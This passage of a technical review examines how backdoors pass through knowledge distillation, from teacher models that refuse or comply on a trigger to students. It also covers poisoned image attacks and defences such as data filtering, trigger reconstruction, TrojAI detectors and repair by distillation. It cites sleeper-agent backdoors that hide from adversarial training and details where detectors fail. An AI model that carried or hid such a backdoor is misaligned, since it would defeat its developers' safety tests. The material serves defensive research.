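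This outcome is almost inevitable, because a student can hardly learn a distinction that its targets no longer contain. But the experiment rules out the possibility that the odd prompts alone make the student less cautious. In a second version, the researchers kept the size of the teacher's reaction but reversed its direction for half of the pairs. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some settings the student complied more often without the trigger. Fu and colleagues base a defence on the same kind of comparison.

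### Backdoors that appear late in training

The mathematics of the on-policy loss suggests that a backdoor may pass very slowly at first. Let $p$ be the student's probability of starting a compliant answer, and let $q_T$ and $q_C$ be the teacher's probabilities of doing so with and without the trigger. If refusal is the only alternative, a formula that Fu and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\text{extra push towards complying} = p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q_T}{1-q_T}-\log\frac{q_C}{1-q_C}\right]$$

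up to a constant factor. With the teacher's 80% and 2% from the example above, the bracket is about 5.3. A student that would comply 2% of the time gets a push of 0.10. If it would comply only once in 10,000 attempts, the push is about 200 times weaker. As the student becomes more willing to comply, the push grows, reaching 1.3 when $p$ is 50%. A well-behaved student could therefore seem unaffected for a long time and then change quickly.

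Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* They studied the case where developers use on-policy distillation to make a model safer. The teacher refuses harmful requests very reliably unless they contain the trigger. The transfer sets had 1,000 clean prompts and between 10 and 100 triggered ones.

When teacher and student were both 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, 3% exposure gave a success rate of about 67%, and 1% exposure gave a rate near zero. When training continued on the 1% data, which contained 10 triggered prompts, the success rate was still near zero after 8 passes through the data but reached about 67% after 16. For two 7-billion-parameter models, the rate at 1% exposure was 27% after 16 passes, and most of the increase came in the last two.

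Larger teachers needed more exposure to pass the backdoor to smaller students:

| Teacher and student | Exposure | Success rate, standard training | Success rate after 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion to 3 billion | 1% | Near 0% | 67% |
| 3 billion to 1.5 billion | 1% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| 3 billion to 1.5 billion | 3% | Near 0% | 81% |
| 3 billion to 1.5 billion | 10% | 98% | Not given here |

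After standard training, the students complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, a lower rate than before distillation. A developer who ran ordinary safety tests would conclude that the training had worked.

Luo and colleagues suggest a reason for the delay that fits the formula. To save memory, most implementations compare teacher and student at each position on only a few tokens to which the student gives high probability. If the student gives a compliant opening almost no probability, a high probability from the teacher has no direct effect. In the experiment with 10 triggered prompts, the overlap between the teacher's and student's high-probability tokens grew slowly for 8 passes and then faster, as did the backdoor.

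The number of tokens compared also matters. With 1% exposure, the success rate after 12 passes was above 40% when the loss covered the student's 4 or 16 most likely tokens, but near zero when it covered only the token the student had written. Using only the written token usually delayed the backdoor, but the experiments give no reason to think it would prevent the backdoor.

The two studies' results are easier to reconcile by the number of triggered prompts than by their share of the transfer set. A share of 0.5% was enough for Fu and colleagues, while 1% did almost nothing in Luo and colleagues' standard training. But Fu and colleagues' 0.5% is about 50 prompts, and the 3% that worked for Luo and colleagues is 30 prompts, which the student saw several times. As in data poisoning, the number may matter more than the share. Neither study tested this by changing the size of the transfer set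 while keeping the number of triggered prompts fixed.

### Did the backdoor come from the teacher?

If the transfer set contains the trigger, a student might learn the backdoor from those examples regardless of where the answers came from. Sumit and colleagues tested this with the refusal backdoor described earlier, whose trigger is a rare two-letter string. They also tested whether a student learns the same rule as its teacher or a broader one, such as refusing after any unusual string.

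To distinguish these, they measure selectivity. Let $A$ be the share of requests that a model refuses when the exact trigger is present, and $C_j$ the share it refuses when the $j$th of six other two-letter strings takes its place. Then

$$S = A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

A model that reacts only to the trigger has a selectivity near 1. A selectivity of zero can mean that the model has no backdoor or refuses after every string, so selectivity has to be reported with the refusal rates for the trigger and for other strings. For example, one group of Qwen teachers refused 96% of requests with the trigger and 51% with another string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03, so the backdoor had not passed to them.

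Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The distilled students learned from a backdoored teacher's answers and probabilities. For comparison, Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The table gives average selectivities over three runs.

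| Student | Position of the trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | End of the request | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, 1 billion | End of the request | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | End of the request | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
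| Gemma, 1 billion | Random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

When the trigger came at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from 150 examples without a teacher. They refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests and were almost as selective as the distilled students. The Qwen student refused 95% of triggered requests with a teacher but only about 10% without one, no more than it refused after other strings. When the trigger's position varied, the teacher made a clear difference for Llama and Gemma, but the Qwen students did not learn the backdoor with or without one.

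The students did not simply copy their teachers' rules, and where the trigger works evidently depends on where it appeared in the student's own training data. The three Llama teachers trained with the trigger at the end had selectivities between 0.09 and 0.61, but their students were all near 0.91. The corresponding Gemma teachers refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests when the trigger was moved to the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those requests, but still refused 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Gemma students trained without a teacher also refused mainly when the trigger was at the end.

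Even the Qwen result does not show that the small student needed a backdoored teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained another group of students on the teacher's text without its probabilities. These students refused 62% of triggered requests, compared with about 10% for students trained without a teacher. Both groups were trained on the same refusal to the same 150 poisoned prompts, so the difference must come from the answers to the 2,850 clean prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student can imitate text from its own model family more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples.

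If so, a clean teacher's answers to the clean prompts might have helped just as much. Combining those answers with the same 150 refusals could test this, but Sumit and colleagues did not run that experiment.

These results make it hard to attribute a student's backdoor to its teacher. In the distilled students, the teacher was clearly part of the cause, because a clean one would have answered the 150 prompts normally. The prompts were also part of the cause, because selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family without triggered prompts, and 60 triggered prompts were not enough for Qwen. But a clean teacher and a dataset with 150 poisoned answers could produce much the same Llama or Gemma student. An investigator who has only the student cannot distinguish these cases, and would need the stored answers or access to the teacher.

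A mismatch between teacher and student doesn't rule out the teacher as the source of the student's refusals either. Someone who tested a Gemma pair with the trigger in the middle of the request would find a backdoor in the teacher and very little in the student, even though the student learned its refusals from that teacher.

### A clean teacher with poisoned images

Ma and colleagues plant a backdoor through a clean teacher. They alter pictures of deer until the teacher classifies them as frogs, then add a white square to the altered pictures.

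The square becomes the trigger because it looks the same in every altered picture and always comes with the answer "frog", while the other alterations vary from picture to picture. Ma and colleagues tested the students on ordinary pictures of deer with only the square added, so a student that had learned to recognise only the other alterations would not have answered "frog".

On CIFAR-10, the best methods of altering pictures gave success rates of 99% or more, even when the students trained only on the teacher's outputs, without the attacker's false labels. Students distilled on clean data classified only 3% to 4% of the same test pictures as frogs. Ordinary poisoning, with wrong labels on unaltered pictures, worked nearly every time when students learned only from the labels and almost never when they learned only from the teacher.

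The attack's success depends a lot on how the attacker alters the picture. When students learned only from the teacher, a method that changes the picture in a single step succeeded 24% of the time, and one designed to make nearly invisible changes succeeded 6% of the time. Ma and colleagues think that in these cases the teacher's wrong answers were less stable, or that the students relied on traces of the alteration instead of the square.

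Ma and colleagues give poisoning rates as a percentage of the deer pictures, not of the whole training set. They report a success rate of about 75% at "10% poisoning". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 deer pictures among its 50,000 training images, so the attacker altered 500 images, or 1% of the total. In the main experiments, the attacker altered all the deer pictures.

The students were also rather weak. Under the strongest attacks, they classified 75% to 82% of clean pictures correctly, while networks in the label-flipping experiments described earlier exceeded 90% on the same dataset. The clean students were no better, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the attack, but it remains unclear how well the attack works on students that someone would want to use.

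A second set of experiments used ten classes from ImageNet and an image generator that gradually turns a chihuahua into an Egyptian cat. The attacker kept pictures that still look like a chihuahua to a person but the teacher classifies as a cat. The attack succeeded 90% to 94% of the time on students trained only on the teacher's outputs.

This test seems easier than the one on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues describe a training set in which every cat example carried the square. Clean students also classified 9% to 22% of the triggered chihuahuas as cats, so the backdoor accounts for 72 to 81 percentage points of the success rate. In one of the three architecture pairs, the backdoored student's accuracy on clean images was only 51%, compared with 77% for a clean student.

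The attacker needs to know how the teacher responds, but doesn't need to control the labels or the distillation process. The methods that worked best use the teacher's gradients, which are easy to get if the teacher is a public model. A developer who discovers such an attack has to replace the inputs, because running the same trusted teacher on them again would produce the same wrong answers, and a different teacher might share some of the mistakes.

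### Inputs made by a model

Sometimes a developer has no suitable data, perhaps because the teacher learned from medical records or photographs of faces that its owner cannot share. The developer may then use synthetic inputs, and whoever supplies them can add a trigger. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a poisoned image generator that puts the trigger into its pictures of the target class. A classifier trained on these pictures learns to associate the trigger with that class.

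In data-free distillation, the developer gets the inputs from the teacher instead. A typical method trains a generator $P$ to produce images on which teacher $h$ and student $g$ disagree, while the student learns to remove the disagreement:

$$\max_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big)\Big], \qquad \min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,g(x)\big)\Big]$$

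This is a sensible way to find out what the student still has to learn. Unfortunately, the backdoor is one of those things.

The earlier toy teacher, $h(x)=x_1+5x_2$, shows why. Suppose the student has learned the genuine evidence $x_1$ but does not respond to the trigger $x_2$. Their disagreement, measured by squared error, is $25x_2^2$, which is zero on clean inputs, 0.25 at $x_2=0.1$ and 25 when the full trigger is present. A generator that searches for disagreement will increase $x_2$ step by step, without being given any information about the trigger. If the teacher ignored $x_2$ below 0.5, small steps would not lead the generator to the trigger. An efficient generator also could not find the valid signature that activates a cryptographic backdoor.

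In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this risk on ten kinds of backdoor. They distilled each CIFAR-10 teacher once with 10,000 clean images and then with three data-free methods. Two of these methods train synthetic images to expose disagreement between the teacher and student, and the third uses small patches cut from a single unrelated photograph. The table shows attack success rates for one of the synthetic-image methods.

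| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Small patterned square | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% |
| Watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Blended picture | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| Larger patterned square | 99.6% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| Plain square | 97.8% | 9.1% | 37.8% |
| Clean-label attack | 94.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
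| Invisible pattern, first type | 99.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| Invisible pattern, second type | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint wave | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Depending on which of the three data-free methods was used, between three and eight of the ten backdoors transferred to the student with a success rate above 90%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues think that triggers spread over the whole image are harder to transfer, but the blended picture is an exception, so this can only be part of the explanation. Transfer also depends on the teacher. When they used a deeper network as the teacher, the grid's success rate on the student fell from 96.9% to 4.6%.

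They name two possible causes. The first is bad inputs, where the generator's search for disagreement may lead it to the trigger, as in the toy model. The second is bad supervision, where the teacher's answers can carry the backdoor even when nobody has searched for inputs that activate it. The photograph patches are the best evidence for bad supervision. Nobody had optimised them against the teacher, but the watermark backdoor still passed with a 100% success rate and the grid with 99.6%.

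A plausible reason is that the teacher gives uncertain predictions on these patches, and some of them activate the same parts of the network as the trigger does. To check this, Hong, Zeng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered images from its outputs on clean ones, then applied it to the patches. It flagged three to four times as many patches when the trigger was the watermark, which passes to students, as when it was an invisible trigger, which does not. The same test was inconclusive for the synthetic images, so the evidence for the first cause is mostly theoretical.

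Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this idea some support in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*. They studied teachers trained to work well on one kind of image and to give different answers on another, which can be images with a trigger. The generators that made synthetic images for distillation drifted towards the second kind. When a teacher had been trained on photographs and digits, for instance, the synthetic images combined features of both.

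The search for disagreement is one reason, and another is that many generators also try to match training-image statistics stored in the teacher's layers. If some of the training images contained a trigger, the statistics reflect those images too. Using the statistics to make synthetic images more realistic may also make them more like the triggered ones.

Language models seem less likely to reveal their backdoors this way when they simply generate text. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) examined synthetic text from models trained on poisoned data and found that less than 0.1% of it contained the poison, even when as much as 40% of the training data was poisoned. The paper concludes that models trained on such text are unlikely to pick up the attack. That may be too optimistic for large datasets, because 0.1% of a million documents is 1,000, and some of the students above learned a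 backdoor from far fewer examples.

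## What can a defender check under each threat model?

A defender may be able to inspect the training data, the teacher, the training run, or only the finished model. Most checks assume a particular kind of backdoor, so a defender can easily run a check that could never have found the backdoor they are looking for.

### Checking the training data

A well-known filter from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, lets the attack succeed first, then uses the backdoored network to find the poisoned examples:

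1. The defender trains a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, the defender collects the network's internal features $R(x_i)$ for every example with that label and subtracts their average $\hat R$.
3. A singular value decomposition gives the direction $v$ in which these features vary most.
4. Each example gets an outlier score, $\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch.

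Suppose the "bird" class contains thousands of birds and a few hundred planes with a trigger. The network learns to treat the trigger as very strong evidence for "bird", which puts the planes far from the real birds in its feature space. Comparing raw pixels does not separate the two groups.

On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 made the trigger work about 90% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the trigger's success rate was within one percentage point of its rate on a clean network. But the defender has to guess how many images are poisoned and, without knowing the target class, has to filter every class. With a guess of 250, the filter deletes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean.

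The threat model is ordinary data poisoning. The attacker may know the data, the architecture and the training method, but the user does the training. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned examples within a label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups if

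$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. That rises to about 2,450 if one example in a million is poisoned, so the guarantee doesn't help against a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge collection of web text.

Some clean-label attacks also get past the filter. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and have similar features. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and set the filter to flag 135 images, more than the 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images.

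*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the filter to code models, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) adapts it to federated learning by having each participant run it on their own data. This could protect an honest participant who has collected poisoned examples, but a malicious participant can skip the step.

Like other searches for a poisoned minority, the filter has little to find when the inputs are clean and one teacher labels them all. This is an inference from the method's assumptions, not an experimental result. If some prompts contain the trigger and the developer stores the teacher's answers, the stored data again contains a poisoned minority, and searching for it makes more sense.

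### Checking a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training data to filter, but can try to work out the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, does this separately for each class $t$. It searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which says where the pattern goes, that together turn clean images into members of that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(g((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

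Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term keeps the mask small. The defender then compares the masks for each class. For example, getting the model to classify every sign as "yield" might require repainting half the picture, while "speed limit" might take only a sticker-sized patch. A class with an unusually small mask is probably the target of a backdoor.

The defender needs the weights and some clean images, but no knowledge of the trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is small and the same for every input, so it does not cover input-specific triggers. It is also slow. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give its running time for a classifier with 250 classes as more than eight days.

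Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. In a simple version, the defender collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from each, and trains a linear classifier on the differences to tell the two groups apart. The defender then subtracts the same reference weights from the suspect model's and applies the classifier to the result. This takes very little time per model, but it requires a labeled collection of similar models, and a positive result does not reveal the trigger.

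Much of the evidence on both approaches comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives results as an AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

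| Models tested | Linear weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning agents, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The third row shows that linear weight analysis did no better than guessing on the 2023 object detectors, which were more varied than the 2022 detectors, with their two architectures and one dataset. The method works well if the suspect model resembles the models the defender already has. Its accuracy also depends on how the suspect was trained. In networks trained from random weights, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so weights in the same position can have different functions in two models. Sorting the weights by size raised the AUC for one set of such networks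 from 0.54 to 0.87, but lowered it for one set of fine-tuned models from 0.98 to 0.81.

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it can mistake a clean model's weaknesses for a backdoor. In object detectors, patches that nobody planted can work more than half the time, so finding an effective trigger does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

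Newer detectors are much faster. HTell, by Yu and colleagues, examines only a classifier's head, the last part, which turns internal features into class scores. Backdoor training tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class, because the trigger has to override everything else. HTell therefore feeds random features into the head and checks whether one class gets an unusually strong response. It needs no images or gradients and takes about 13 milliseconds per model. On more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image classifiers, it caught 99.0% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean models. It relies on a head that chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it does not carry over directly to chat models.

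### Detectors for language models

A different method, BAIT, won TrojAI's language model rounds. It searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence makes each word of that sentence a strong predictor of the next, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT therefore adds each possible first token to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them all with the same unlikely text. It had an AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, against an average of 0.61 for older methods, and a perfect score in the competition.

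That score was measured only on backdoors with fixed target sentences. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests produces different text each time, so BAIT has no single sentence to find. The competition models also had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. The programme's evaluators ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with weaker triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. An earlier test on question-answering models was more encouraging, with a median loss of less than 0.05 in AUC.

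Distilled students often have weaker backdoors than their teachers. A scanner tuned on near-perfect backdoors may miss one whose trigger works only 60% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the student has no backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores do not really contradict this, because the programme did not cover models much above 7 billion parameters, reasoning models or agents, and its language model tests used fairly simple attacks. It also excluded malicious architectures on the grounds that a buyer can find them by inspecting the design, but most reviewers in the user study described earlier missed an inserted branch. No efficient inspection of the weights can detect certain cryptographic backdoors.

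One of the programme's most successful methods for cases with little data used distillation to detect backdoors. The defender distils several students from the suspect model and tests statistically whether they differ from it. The method assumes that a student learns the ordinary task but not the backdoor. A backdoor designed to survive distillation would undermine the method, because the students might then match the suspect model's outputs on triggered inputs too.

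### Distillation as a repair

Distillation can also remove a backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, assume a defender who has received a backdoored image classifier and has clean, labelled images equal to 5% of the training set. The repair goes as follows:

1. The defender makes a copy of the suspect network and fine-tunes it on the clean images. This copy becomes the teacher.
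2. The original, still backdoored network becomes the student.
3. At several layers, the defender computes an attention map for both networks. The map adds up the squared activations at each position in the image, which shows where the network responds most strongly.
4. The student trains on the clean images and their labels, with an extra penalty when its maps differ from the teacher's.

If $A_S$ and $A_T$ are the student's and teacher's maps at one layer, the penalty is

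$$\left\|\frac{A_T}{\|A_T\|}-\frac{A_S}{\|A_S\|}\right\|$$

Across six attacks, the average success rate fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, compared with 37.4% after fine-tuning alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. The student's backdoor was much weaker than that of its teacher, which was only a fine-tuned copy. However, Li and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that the method still left a noticeable success rate, and proposed a version that also matches the relations between attention maps.

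Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on image encoders in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* and varied the student's starting point. In each case below, the teacher was a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored encoder. The figures are averages over three tasks for the BadEncoder attack, which gives triggered pictures the features of a reference picture.

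| Student starts as | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.2% | 75.9% |
| The backdoored encoder | 27.5% | 69.5% |
| A blank encoder | 17.5% | 70.2% |
| An encoder trained briefly on clean data | 15.3% | 68.8% |

The abstract reports a fall from 80.87% to 27.51%, which seems to compare an average over two attacks with the result for one. Starting from the backdoored encoder preserved the most of the backdoor. Smaller differences are less certain because several pairs of figures are repeated for two kinds of student, which may be a copying error. The success rates also include images that already belong to the target class, so even a perfect repair would leave a success rate of 10% on a balanced ten-class task.

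Distillation on clean data removes these backdoors but can pass others on. The earlier toy model, with score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, shows why. A backdoored model has $w_2=5$ and a clean one has $w_2=0$. Distillation changes $w_2$ only if some training inputs have a little of the trigger feature $x_2$.

| Teacher and student at the start | Training inputs have $x_2=0$ | Some training inputs have $x_2=0.1$ |
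|---|---|---|
| Backdoored teacher, clean student | $w_2$ stays at 0, so no backdoor passes | $w_2$ moves to 5, and the backdoor passes |
| Clean teacher, backdoored student | $w_2$ stays at 5, so the backdoor remains | $w_2$ moves to 0, and the backdoor disappears |

Distilling on clean data moves the student towards the teacher, whichever of them has the backdoor, but only if the data resembles the trigger. Otherwise, the student stays as it was. Distillation on clean data is therefore not a defence in itself, because whether it helps depends on which model is trustworthy and on the student's starting weights.

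Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone cut the success rate of a black-and-white patch trigger from 100% to 17%. They suggest that the black edges created by randomly shifting the clean images may have acted somewhat like the trigger. Training on such images with correct labels would teach the network to ignore the trigger.

A developer could repair a suspect teacher in this way before distilling from it. But the experiments cover only ordinary backdoors, not ones designed to transfer to students. The method also cannot remove a malicious branch in the architecture.

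### Intervening during distillation

A developer who runs the distillation can also alter what the teacher contributes. Fu and colleagues built a defence for on-policy distillation on their finding that the backdoor passes through the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger:

1. For each prompt $x$, the developer sets aside common words and treats the rare ones as possible triggers.
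2. A language model helps to replace a rare word with a synonym, and further checks confirm that the meaning has not changed. The result is a second prompt, $x^R$.
3. The student writes a response to the original prompt.
4. At each token, the teacher computes its probabilities twice, as $q$ after the original prompt and $q^R$ after the rewritten one.
5. If the two differ by more than a threshold $\tau$, the student learns from $q^R$. Otherwise it learns from $q$.

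The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $M=(q+q^R)/2$:

$$s=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^R\,\|\,M)$$

The earlier teacher starts a compliant answer with probability 80% when the trigger is present and 2% when it is absent. This makes $s$ about 0.38, far above the recommended threshold of 0.0025, so the student learns from the 2%. But a harmless change from 46% to 54% would also exceed the threshold. Replacing words with synonyms often changes the probability of an answer's wording by that much, which probably explains part of the defense's downside.

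The table shows this loss for the 3-billion-parameter Llama pair with 2% trigger exposure. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU is a set of exam questions.

| Threshold | Attack success rate | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

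The recommended threshold cut the success rate from 89.2% without a defence to 15.0%, and false triggers from 15.8% to 5.0%. The best older method, ONION, which deletes words that seem out of place, reduced the success rate to 30.8%. At the recommended threshold, the student scores about 7 points lower on IFEval and 4 points lower on MMLU than at the loosest threshold in the table. Fu and colleagues give no IFEval or MMLU scores for an undefended student, so the total drop is unclear. The developer also has to run the teacher twice for every token and rewrite the prompts.

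The test suits the defence rather well, because the attack hides its trigger among rare words that have natural synonyms, and the defence replaces those same words. A defender would need another defence against a trigger made of common words, which would survive the first step, or a trigger such as a company's name, which has no synonym.

### Further training on clean data

Many developers will fine-tune a model anyway, but this may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that their backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find in tests even though the backdoor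 was still there.

Later results are mostly similar. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate only from 89.2% to 55.0%, and the false trigger rate doubled to 31.7%, so the student also became less safe without the trigger. The coding and terminal agents described earlier also kept their backdoors. Clean training seems to help most when its examples contradict the backdoor, as when clean preference training removed the refusal backdoor. However, a developer who doesn't know the target behaviour can't deliberately choose such examples.

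TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. It scored each method's fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success removed multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary performance kept, so a perfect repair scores 1. For image classifiers, a method that corrects the network's internal activations while the network runs scored at least 0.94. On the leaderboard shown for language models, the best entry scored 0.52.

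A more drastic method, selective amnesia, trains an image or text classifier on random labels until it loses both its real task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the real task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. Reese and colleagues call the method promising but still consider complete backdoor removal an unsolved problem.

### Comparing a student with its teacher

The developer has to test the student as well as the teacher, because a backdoor can be dormant in the teacher and active only in the student. SCAR was designed to produce such backdoors. Trigger reconstruction on a teacher with one would search for a trigger that doesn't activate the backdoor in that model. A biased teacher like those in Phantom Transfer may have no trigger, and then the developer has to look for changes in the student's general attitudes.

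When there is a suspected trigger, Sumit and colleagues recommend a comparison in four steps:

- Give the teacher and student the same requests, with the trigger and with nothing added. Otherwise, differences between the requests could look like differences between the models.
- Repeat the requests with several control strings in place of the trigger.
- Put the trigger in more than one position.
- Train another student on the same prompts without the teacher, using human-written answers and the target behaviour on triggered prompts.

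Each step changed how they interpreted at least one of their own experiments. Distilling one more student from a clean teacher would show whether the trigger also fools models without a backdoor.

The choice of control strings can decide the result. Sumit and colleagues also trained Qwen teachers to refuse after a certain eight-word sentence about outside circumstances. The teachers' selectivity was only 0.17 when the controls were other sentences about circumstances, such as the weather, but 0.93 when the controls were sentences about how to write the reply. Someone who tried only the second kind would have concluded that the backdoor was precise, although the teachers also refused after many sentences that resembled the trigger. Controls should include near misses, such as the trigger in capital letters, which the tests with rare strings lacked.

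The comparison takes some work, since each model answered 120 requests in eight versions, eight times each (7,680 responses), and every extra student needs its own training run. The comparison cannot discover an unknown trigger, so it is most useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and to investigators who already suspect a particular trigger.

### Which check suits which threat

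In the table below, plain entries are based on experiments, and entries in italics are based on reasoning alone. A question mark means none of the studies discussed above tested the pairing, and a dash means the check does not apply. "Works" means the check helped considerably in tests, though it may not catch or remove every backdoor. The last column assumes the defender already suspects a particular trigger.

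| Threat model | Filter the data | Inspect the model | Train further on clean data, with or without attention distillation | Replace suspicious teacher probabilities | Compare teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, wrong labels | Works on images | Works on images, mixed on language models | Works on images, mixed on language models | – | – |
| Poisoned data, correct labels | Fails if the trigger is hidden | Works on images | Works on images | – | – |
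| Model trained or edited by someone else | – | Works on images, mixed on language models | Works on images, mixed on language models | – | – |
| Malicious architecture | – | ? | Fails, even with full retraining | – | – |
| Malicious teacher, clean inputs | *Little to find* | ? | ? | *Misses triggers made of common words* | Partly tested, mostly without control strings |
| Malicious teacher, some triggered prompts | ? | ? | Removes part of the backdoor | Works for rare words, at a cost | Works |
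| Backdoor dormant in the teacher | *Little to find* | *No working trigger to find in the teacher* | ? | ? | Partly tested, without students of a clean teacher |
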